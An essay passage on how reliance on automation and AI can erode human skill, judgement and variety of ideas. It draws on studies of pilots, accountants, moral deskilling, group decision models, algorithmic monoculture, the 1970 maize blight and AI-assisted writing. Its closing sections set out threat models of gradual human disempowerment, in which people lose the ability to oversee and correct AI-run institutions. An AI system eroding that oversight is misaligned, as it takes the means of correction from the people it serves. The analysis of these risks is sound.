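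The accounting manager regretted losing the program, though he saw some good in having to understand the work again. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency for the trouble. He may be right that the software was worth having. A few difficult years could be less of a burden than a decade of tedious calculations by hand, and the problem arose because the firm withdrew the program without an equivalent replacement.

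### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with reliable automation longer than most professionals, and simulators let researchers test them safely without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

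However, hand control can weaken without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Budzyń and colleagues' reply to the letters cites this study as evidence that too much automation weakens manual skill. But long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings, so they would get less practice even in an aircraft with little automation. The two studies are compatible if pilots lose some precision but remain competent.

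Casner's study fits Bainbridge's argument well, because pilots must work out what has gone wrong when automation fails. But the researchers tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so they couldn't show that they had once been better. Tracking a position without a map may simply be harder than holding a course.

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 is often cited as an example of this danger. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised what was happening. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Their lack of training may therefore have contributed to the crash as much as any loss of skill.

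Yet flying has become much safer over the decades in which automation spread. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that worldwide one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, training, weather forecasts and air traffic control contributed to this improvement along with automation. Any harm to safety from pilots losing skill has been small compared with these combined gains. Passengers have good reason to prefer a modern aircraft with a slightly rusty pilot to an old one with a pilot in constant practice, though a modern aircraft with a well-practised pilot would be better still.

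### Does moral judgement need practice too?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the argument to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts from Aristotle's view that people develop good moral judgement by repeatedly facing situations that call for it, acting, and learning from the results and from others. They learn to notice what matters, such as the fear of a patient who insists she is fine, and to fit their response to the person. Vallor distinguishes this skill from virtue, since someone may know how to comfort a patient but not care enough to do it. Caring is not enough either, because a person who lacks the skill will often comfort the patient badly.

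If moral skill depends on practice, a technology that removes chances to practise can weaken it, just as a machine can weaken a craft. Vallor's examples include weapons that select their own targets, digital media that divide people's attention, and robots that look after the sick and old. A care robot might wash and feed an old man well, but his daughter would then miss the daily experience of caring for him, which might have taught her patience and how to read another person's needs.

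This is close to Mill's argument about the despot and has a similar gap. The daughter still gets plenty of practice in patience from friends, colleagues and perhaps children. Losing one kind of practice will matter little if moral skill transfers easily between parts of life. Otherwise, the loss is real but narrower. For example, a soldier can't learn restraint under fire at home, so an army that automated most of its fighting might have few people left who understood what they were authorising.

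People can also learn the wrong things from practice. Years of exhausting caregiving make some people resentful, and combat can make soldiers callous. Vallor's argument therefore depends on people having the right kind of practice, with enough time and support to learn from it.

Direct evidence of moral deskilling is scarce. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel and colleagues, 2023) asked 767 Americans whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. Their answers shifted towards the advice they had read, yet most believed they would have answered the same way without it. They failed to judge the advice well, but a study done in a single sitting can't show that anyone's moral ability had declined.

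Surveys of empathy cover a longer period and give Vallor little support. Konrath and colleagues found in 2011 that American students' scores on an empathy questionnaire had fallen since 1979, and many commentators blamed digital media. In a 2023 update, they found that scores had been rising again since about 2008, while smartphones were spreading. Neither trend is strong evidence about technology and moral skill, because many other things also changed and the questionnaire records how people describe themselves.

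Vallor accepts that technology can also improve moral skill, hence the word "upskilling" in her title. A robot that lifts patients could leave a nurse with the energy to listen to them, but only if her employer lets her use the time saved that way. If the hospital gave her more patients instead, she would have less practice in listening than before.

Some tools might train moral attention directly. In *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera and colleagues, 2018), some people experienced a virtual-reality story about becoming homeless and others read a written version. Afterwards, 82% of the virtual-reality group signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with 67% of the readers. This supports the idea that technology can direct people's moral attention. But signing a petition only shows concern for one cause, and someone can be very concerned and still misjudge what would help, so the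 experiment doesn't test whether people become better at difficult decisions.

### How much of the evidence concerns judgement?

Of the three professions, pilots provide the most relevant test, because diagnosing a fault is a large part of judging what to do about it. But simulator faults have known causes. Captains also have to make decisions that no one can mark as right or wrong in advance, such as whether to divert a flight when a passenger falls ill and the nearest airport has poor weather.

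Research on auditors, who check companies' accounts, adds some support. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) cite studies that link long use of computerised decision aids to a decline in auditors' knowledge, both of facts and of how to do the work. They also cite a study that found no loss of skill among staff who used company-wide business software. Auditors need such knowledge to judge well, but a test of knowledge doesn't measure how well they use it in an unfamiliar case.

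Other experiments examine one part of judgement, knowing when to distrust advice. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate at diagnosis than they were with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong *automation bias*. It can harm patients even if no one has lost any skill. To show that it results from lost judgement, researchers would have to find that people get worse at catching errors the longer they rely on a tool.

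The evidence that experts lose judgement is therefore mostly indirect. Some professionals lose, or never gain, routine skills and knowledge, and it is reasonable to expect their judgement to suffer where it depends on them. It is not known how much it suffers, or whether experts put their freed attention to better use, as van de Sande suggests.

A more direct study would compare experts who had relied on a tool for years with similar experts who had not. Both groups would decide unfamiliar cases without help and explain their reasons. Because there would be no answer key, experienced people would have to assess those reasons. Such people are easy to find while a profession still has members who learned to work unaided, but they will become harder to find as those members retire.

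## Can better choices leave a society with too little variety?

A profession can survive one member's lapse of judgement if a colleague notices it, which is more likely when colleagues make different mistakes. If everyone turns to the same excellent source, each may decide better than before, but they will all make the same mistake when the source is wrong.

### Why might variety matter?

Mill gave the best-known defence of variety in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that fallible people need different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions, because they learn what a way of life is worth by trying it. He expected few of these experiments to improve on existing practice, but thought that without the people who make them "human life would become a stagnant pool". He also held that someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing,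 even if the custom is good.

Variety can also limit the damage from an error, because fewer people make it. And it can help a society search for better methods, because people who try different things explore more of the options. Both benefits require some people to keep using methods that currently look second best.

### Eleven judges and one tool

Suppose eleven judges vote on whether a claim is true. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right 99.97% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six judges err on the same claim.

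Now suppose the judges can use a tool that is right 95% of the time. A judge who adopts it halves her error rate. But if all eleven adopt it, they always give the same answer, so the majority is also right only 95% of the time. The group then makes about 170 times as many mistakes as before, even though every judge has improved.

| Judges who adopt the tool | Wrong majorities per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
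| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 5 | 234 |
| 6 or more | 500 |

When the first judge adopts the tool, the majority becomes slightly more reliable, because the tool's independent opinion is better than the one it replaces. Reliability starts to fall when a second judge repeats the tool's answer.

These figures depend heavily on the judges making mistakes independently, and real judges share textbooks, training and evidence. Suppose that the evidence misleads all eleven judges in 5% of cases, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each judge can still be right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only about 95% of the time, so the group loses almost no accuracy by adopting the tool.

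It also matters whether anyone combines the opinions. If each judge decides separate cases alone, the tool halves the number of wrong decisions. But the remaining errors may be harder to escape. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, she can try another, but if every bank uses the same tool, they may all refuse her.

### Do varied teams beat the ablest ones?

The judges choose between two answers, but many problems have thousands, and people look for a good one by improving on what they have. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this kind of search on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had a fixed rule, such as checking the points 1, 4 and 11 steps ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When one searcher could not find a higher value, the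 next took over from the same point.

Over 50 runs, teams of the ten searchers that did best alone reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten randomly chosen searchers reached 94.53. The best searchers used similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places. With twenty searchers on each team, the gap shrank to less than one point.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that every searcher sometimes gets stuck, that some other searcher can always improve on an answer that isn't the best, and that one searcher is better on average than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a large enough randomly chosen team will do better than a team of the same size made up of the individually best searchers, provided the best are picked from a large enough pool.

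In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed how little this theorem proves. Suppose there are six types of searcher. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six types, which together always find the best answer. But the best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly be copies of the single best type, and in the model fifty copies do no better than one. Unsurprisingly, the best searcher does better with five different helpers than with copies of itself. A firm choosing among real applicants is not choosing among identical copies. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed the further assumption that no two answers have the same value.

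She reproduced the simulation. But when she built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than a typical random team, so diversity as Hong and Page measured it can't be the whole explanation. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The more modest claim that top performers who think alike can get stuck at the same point still holds.

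### Can a community settle too soon?

Searchers on the circle see the true value of every point they check, but scientists and doctors have to estimate how good an option is from limited results. They may stop collecting results on an option they have wrongly rejected.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug is known to work 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or worse than the old one. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with. An unlucky run of results can persuade a well-connected community to drop the new drug, and then nobody collects the data that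 would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to end up with the better drug.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times per setting. Fewer connections helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise, they only slowed learning.

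Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. For decades doctors treated stomach ulcers as a problem of excess acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. In the usual account, researchers had given up the bacterial theory because of one study from 1954, in which the gastroenterologist Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. They add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

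The idea that a community should explore for a while before it agrees has broader support than the advice to communicate less. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the same mechanisms do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works. After 1990, variety in ulcer treatment harmed patients for as long as some doctors kept treating ulcers only with antacids.

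### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

The judges adopted their tool without thinking about the majority. Competitors can end up worse off even by their own standards. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for firms that hire from the same pool of applicants in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

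A simplified, invented example shows how better choices can leave too little variety. Two firms want to hire the one outstanding candidate among hundreds. Each firm's own staff rank her first 60% of the time, and the two staffs make independent mistakes. An algorithm that both firms can use ranks her first 70% of the time, second 10% of the time, and far down the list otherwise. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and take the highest-ranked candidate still available.

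| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Firm 1 only | 49% | 39% | 88% |
| Both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The algorithm raises firm 1's chance of hiring the candidate from 42% to 49% if firm 2 doesn't use it, and from 39% to 40% if firm 2 does. The same is true for firm 2, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, down from 42% when neither used it, because the second firm no longer assesses the candidate independently when the algorithm overlooks her. If the algorithm ranked her second 20% of the time instead of 10%, both firms would gain, with a 45% chance each.

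Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof covers a much wider class of rankings. It requires two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice of either is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

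Call the average value of the first hire F, and the average value of the second hire S. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own staff, the firm does better with its staff, because their ranking is independent. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are worth the same.
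2. At that accuracy, the total value when both firms use the algorithm equals F(staff) + S(staff, after a rival with the algorithm).
3. When both firms use their staff, the total is F(staff) + S(staff, after a rival with staff). By the second condition this is larger.
4. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the small improvement doesn't close the gap.

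This loss can occur without any unusual event. The average hire here is slightly worse every year, which firms could easily fail to notice, whereas an epidemic or a financial crisis may expose a shared weakness suddenly.

The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which has two firms and three candidates. In another example, with three firms, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing an algorithm does no harm. In another model, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

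Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This Kleinberg is Robert; Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, if each firm chooses in its own interest, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They conclude that monoculture "is not that bad", but the guarantee still allows up to half the value to be lost, and it weakens if the sources are systematically biased. In the invented example, the firms achieve 80%, which is about nine-tenths of the 88% they could achieve if only one of them used the algorithm.

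### Copying and learning for oneself

The anthropologist Alan Rogers found a similar trap in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), which models how people divide between working things out for themselves and copying others.

Suppose the right way of farming earns 10 a year and the wrong way earns nothing. A farmer can find the right way by running her own trials, which cost 4 and leave her with 6. Or she can copy what a randomly chosen farmer did last year, at no cost. Each year there is a 10% chance that conditions change and last year's methods stop working.

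If almost everyone runs their own trials, the first farmer to copy earns 9 on average, because she is wrong only when conditions have just changed. As copying spreads, farmers increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be years out of date. Average income peaks at about 7.1, when slightly more than half of farmers copy. At that point copiers earn about 8 and the others still earn 6, so more farmers switch to copying until five-sixths of them do. Copying then also earns 6, so every farmer earns the same on average as if nobody copied.

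Farmers who run their own trials create a learning externality, as the programmer did by explaining a fault in public, because their results keep the copiers' information up to date as conditions change. Cutting the cost of a trial from 4 to 2 raises the final average, leaving everyone with 8, whereas making copying cheaper can't raise it.

Rogers' farmers copy blindly, but real people often don't. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) considers people who copy first and experiment only if the copied method disappoints them. If all the farmers did this, and could tell for free that a method had failed, they would earn 9.6 on average. Copying would then greatly benefit everyone, but the benefit depends on the farmers noticing failure and still knowing how to run a trial.

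### The maize blight of 1970

American farmers suffered from a real case of shared error. To produce hybrid maize, seed companies had to keep some plants from pollinating themselves, and for years they hired workers to pull off the tassels by hand. Then they adopted a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which stopped the plants from producing pollen and made most of that work unnecessary. By 1970, about 85% of US maize carried it.

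The trait also made maize highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The epidemic destroyed about 15% of the national crop, a loss of around a billion dollars. Average yields fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970.

Farmers were growing many hybrids from many companies, so counting the names on seed bags would have shown plenty of variety. But nearly all the hybrids had the same type of cytoplasm, which left the crops vulnerable to the disease. Researchers in the Philippines had already reported in 1961 that maize with this cytoplasm was unusually susceptible.

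Seed companies could go back to ordinary maize because it still existed, and average yields reached 88.1 bushels in 1971. Seed banks are kept so that such varieties remain available. The quick recovery makes it harder to say that adopting the trait was a mistake. If the trait had saved 1% of the crop's value every year and caused a 15% loss once in twenty years, the savings would have outweighed the loss. The result would have been better still if companies had planted it less widely.

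### Do people who write with AI write alike?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, and let some of them get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could ask for up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than stories written without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another.

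Each writer who used the model's ideas benefited, but the stories as a group became less varied. This fits the general argument well, but the experiment used only one model, now long out of date, and only one way of asking it for ideas. Wan and Kalman (2025) changed the way of asking in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*. They had the AI system produce plots in the style of ten invented people with different backgrounds and tastes. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories written without AI.

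Other large studies from 2025 mostly found that ideas became less varied when people used AI in the ordinary way. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed five experiments and found less variety with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. When people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine who used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Compared with people working alone, people working with AI produced results that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied.

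In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people earlier suggestions for unusual uses of everyday objects before asking for their own. When many of the suggestions came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied rather than less, but no more creative. These participants saw AI ideas among human ones and had to come up with their own, whereas in many of the other experiments people could submit the AI system's suggestion.

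Using several companies' systems may not restore much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* models how relying on such typical answers could shrink what a whole community knows.

Less variety within each field may allow more variety across fields. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI makes knowledge within each field more uniform, which makes ideas from different fields easier to combine. Shared units of measurement, for example, removed local variety but let engineers use each other's parts. Ghafouri thinks the benefit depends on people questioning and recombining what AI systems give them instead of just accepting it. The argument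 is theoretical, and experiments on a single task can't test it because they don't measure combinations across fields.

### One source for everyone, or many?

People's ideas could also keep growing more similar, because companies train AI systems on text that earlier AI systems have influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop. In the model, each person starts with one imperfect piece of evidence and repeatedly averages the opinions of the people she listens to, until everyone agrees. Ideally, the final opinion would give every person's evidence equal weight.

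People usually listen more to their own group, which distorts a society's final opinion even without AI. In one hypothetical society, the majority group is twice the size of the minority, and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority's evidence should count for 67% of the final opinion, but it counts for 76%.

Suppose an AI system learns from everyone's current opinions and reports a weighted average back to them. People give this report half the weight in forming their next opinion, and the system replaces half of its old output each period. If 90% of the system's training weight falls on the majority, the majority's evidence counts for 86% of the final opinion, a greater distortion than without the AI. If 65% of the training weight falls on the majority, its evidence counts for 68%, which is almost ideal.

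A well-designed system can therefore improve on ordinary conversation, but its designers would need to know how divided the society is and how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that some training weights would help across a range of possible societies if the system updates slowly enough. Practically none would if it updates too quickly, because it keeps learning from opinions it has just shaped.

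Acemoglu and colleagues then compare a single global system with several local ones, which could be specialised AI systems or older institutions such as local newspapers. In this version there are two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. Each local system covers one topic and learns only from the group with evidence about it. The researchers prove that local systems lead to more accurate opinions on both topics than no system. They also prove that replacing the local systems with a global one makes opinions on at least one topic less accurate, because a single set of training weights can't favour both groups.

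The result is less general than it sounds because it assumes that somebody knows which group to trust on each topic, and that the global system can't weight sources differently by topic. A real AI system may well learn to rely on doctors about medicine and farmers about soil. In the model, people also get no new evidence after the start, so nobody can discover that the shared opinion is wrong.

### More papers, fewer topics

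Scientists keep gathering new evidence and are rewarded for originality, so if variety survives anywhere, it should survive among them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists who built on it engaged with each other 22% less.

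These scientists have good reason to adopt AI, even if it narrows the focus of their fields. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards areas with plenty of data, where it works best, and away from questions on which nobody has collected data yet.

The comparison can't show how much of these differences AI caused. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to use new tools, and they would probably publish more anyway. A 4.63% narrowing is also small beside a threefold difference in output. A field that produces many more papers could cover more topics in total even if its AI-assisted work is more concentrated. Most of the period also came before AI systems that can suggest hypotheses or carry out research. Those systems could push scientists towards neglected questions or further into popular ones.

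### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go became more original after a machine surpassed them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and rated their quality with a superhuman program. Quality had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also departed from recorded play more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before.

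Professional Go players seem to have learned from AlphaGo that some of their traditions were mistaken. A community that has settled on its habits too soon can benefit from an outsider that doesn't share them, including a machine. The players also had to choose their moves alone during games, so they had reason to understand the program's ideas rather than just look them up.

But Shin and colleagues compared new moves with past play. If every professional learned the same new opening from the same program, they would all at first count as more original than earlier players, even as their play became more alike. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help people escape old habits, but weaker evidence that they will keep using varied approaches afterwards.

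### When convergence is agreement on the truth

If those players did converge, they may have found better moves. Doctors around the world now treat most bacterial ulcers with antibiotics, and patients would gain nothing if a few doctors returned to the old theory for the sake of variety. The eleven judges would also agree more often if each of them independently became more accurate, and their majority would become more reliable. A fall in variety is therefore not evidence of harm unless we also know why people agree. Doctors who agree because several separate trials gave the same result are better protected against error than doctors who agree because they all consulted one source.

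Agreement on the truth matters less where there is no single right answer. Two very different stories can both be good, and Mill thought people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all.

Mill welcomed convergence on questions of fact. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought that human well-being could almost be measured by that number. But he also saw a loss, because people understand a truth less well when they never have to defend it against an opponent. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, rather than keep false opinions alive. Socrates had provided one by questioning people until they saw that they didn't understand what they claimed to know.

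## When is losing a capacity a harm, and to whom?

Before spinning machines, huge numbers of women could spin thread by hand, and many households depended on the income. Today few people can, newcomers don't learn the skill, and one method has replaced a great many local ones. Yet hardly anyone thinks society is worse off, because mills make cheaper thread and people can spend their time on other things. Evidence that a capacity has declined is therefore not enough to show that the decline has harmed anyone.

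### The case for letting skills go

People have limited time to practise, so a society that kept up every old skill, such as spinning thread by hand, would have less time to learn new ones, such as nursing or programming. If a substitute does the job as well, a fall in unaided performance may simply reflect the effort people have saved.

Most people can't do most jobs, and haven't been able to for centuries. A surgeon and an electrician who rely on each other's skills both live better than they would if each had to do everything. A society may need only a few thousand people with a particular skill. Someone who relies on an AI system to draft a contract may be no worse off than someone who relies on a lawyer.

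The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that an ability does not always belong to the person alone. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks.

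On this view, a withdrawal test measures the wrong thing. Taking away the tool makes the system of person and tool less competent, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain", but nobody would judge a patient's abilities that way. For Clark and Chalmers, a tool only has to be there reliably when a person needs it. A critic might object that a real ability has to go wherever the person goes, but they reply that brains also fail at times, for example when people are drunk. They also accept that another person can do what the notebook does. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered a name, and his wife remembered them for him.

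*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, on which tools support thinking without being part of the mind. But the dispute matters less here than it seems to. Clark and Chalmers recognise that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, stealing it is closer to assault than to theft. So their view makes it more serious when a company owns the tool and can alter it or switch it off. Clark has since worried that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

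The view also suits memory better than judgement. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, and Clark and Chalmers count this among the reasons for treating it as part of his mind. They also imagine a second Otto who has written "51st Street" by mistake and so will walk to the wrong place. Someone who trusted a chatbot in the same way would lack one part of judgement, knowing when to distrust advice. Similarly, *The extended hollowed mind* argues that handing over a calculation or a search for facts is often sensible, but that people who hand over the work of combining and weighing evidence skip the effort that would have taught them to reason.

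### Haven't people always worried about this?

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) places this in a long series of similar alarms. Critics in the eighteenth century feared a mania for novels, and later ones blamed comic books for delinquency and television for violence. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* adds that adults now complain that the young don't read enough, though adults once accused novels of wasting young minds. As its title suggests, people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have experience of it themselves.

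*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current worries about AI may fade as worries about early portable cameras did. This history is a good reason to distrust a feeling of alarm, but a weaker reason to dismiss a measured loss. In Orben's account, research rarely settled the old worries, and the public moved on to the next device. Familiarity could reassure people because they have learned that a technology is harmless, or because they don't remember what it replaced. King Thamus, in the *Phaedrus*, was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, but he was wrong about how much that would matter.

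### Three reasons a loss can matter

The loss of a capacity matters if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The substitute can fail, and people would then need the capacity.
- People need the capacity to oversee or improve the substitute.
- The capacity has final value.

The loss of hand-spinning meets almost none of these conditions. Thousands of mills in many countries are unlikely to fail together, and hand-spinners couldn't clothe the world if the mills did fail. Textile engineers need to understand fibres, but they can do so without being good with a spindle. People who love spinning can still do it as a hobby, and they have more choice about it than most spinners once had.

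### What if the substitute fails?

Every tool can fail. That is a reason to keep the skill it replaced only if the skill would help when the tool fails and no easier backup is available. A commuter whose satnav stops working can usually follow road signs or ask a passer-by. A warship in the middle of an ocean has fewer options, and an enemy may jam its satellite signals. The US Naval Academy dropped training in navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because of the risk of jamming.

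When a machine fails, the best backup may be another machine rather than an older human skill such as steering by the stars. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, because interference with satellite signals had forced some of its aircraft to turn back. The solution was to give pilots a way of approaching the airport that used equipment on the ground instead of satellites.

Political judgement is harder to back up. Suppose a government's officials, with or without AI, run the country so well that citizens stop following what they do. If a later government is corrupt or incompetent, citizens have to notice, agree on what is wrong and find better leaders. An airport can install a second landing system in case the first fails, but a country has no second public to take over if its citizens can't do this. If Mill is right that learning to judge a government takes years of practice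 in public affairs, they also can't relearn it quickly.

### Who could correct the substitute?

People may still need a capacity even while its substitute works, because someone has to decide what the substitute should do and notice when it does something else. The Finnish accountants who couldn't say what their new software needed to do had lost this kind of knowledge. Rohde calls such a loss *capability debt*, by analogy with technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that someone will have to fix later.

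*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. The danger is that they lose this influence and can't realistically regain it. A few skilled mapmakers and engineers can correct a navigation system for everyone, but a few experts aren't enough in government, because citizens may need to correct the experts too.

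Citizens could also lose the power to correct their government even if they remained just as good at judging it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen if institutions stopped needing people.

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting. They also influence them simply by being necessary. A state needs workers it can tax, officials who carry out its decisions, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
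3. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use them.
4. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, with AI systems in its offices and its police, has less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them. They may still vote, but officials lose less by ignoring them.
5. Other institutions may not make up for this. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, they become more dependent on it just as it becomes less dependent on them.

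Kulveit and colleagues use *relative disempowerment* to describe a situation in which people grow richer, crime falls and public services improve, but people have less and less say in where society is going. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, although their cultures are marginal in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is closer to Mill's good despotism because the results stay good.

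Mill worried that people would lose the ability to judge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people would lose their bargaining power. Each loss could make the other worse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this could happen when institutions bypass human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck. People then get less practice at judging, and eventually they keep their votes but lack the expertise and standing to contest a decision.

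In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who are losing work and influence usually resist. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be better organised, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled, and cites the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

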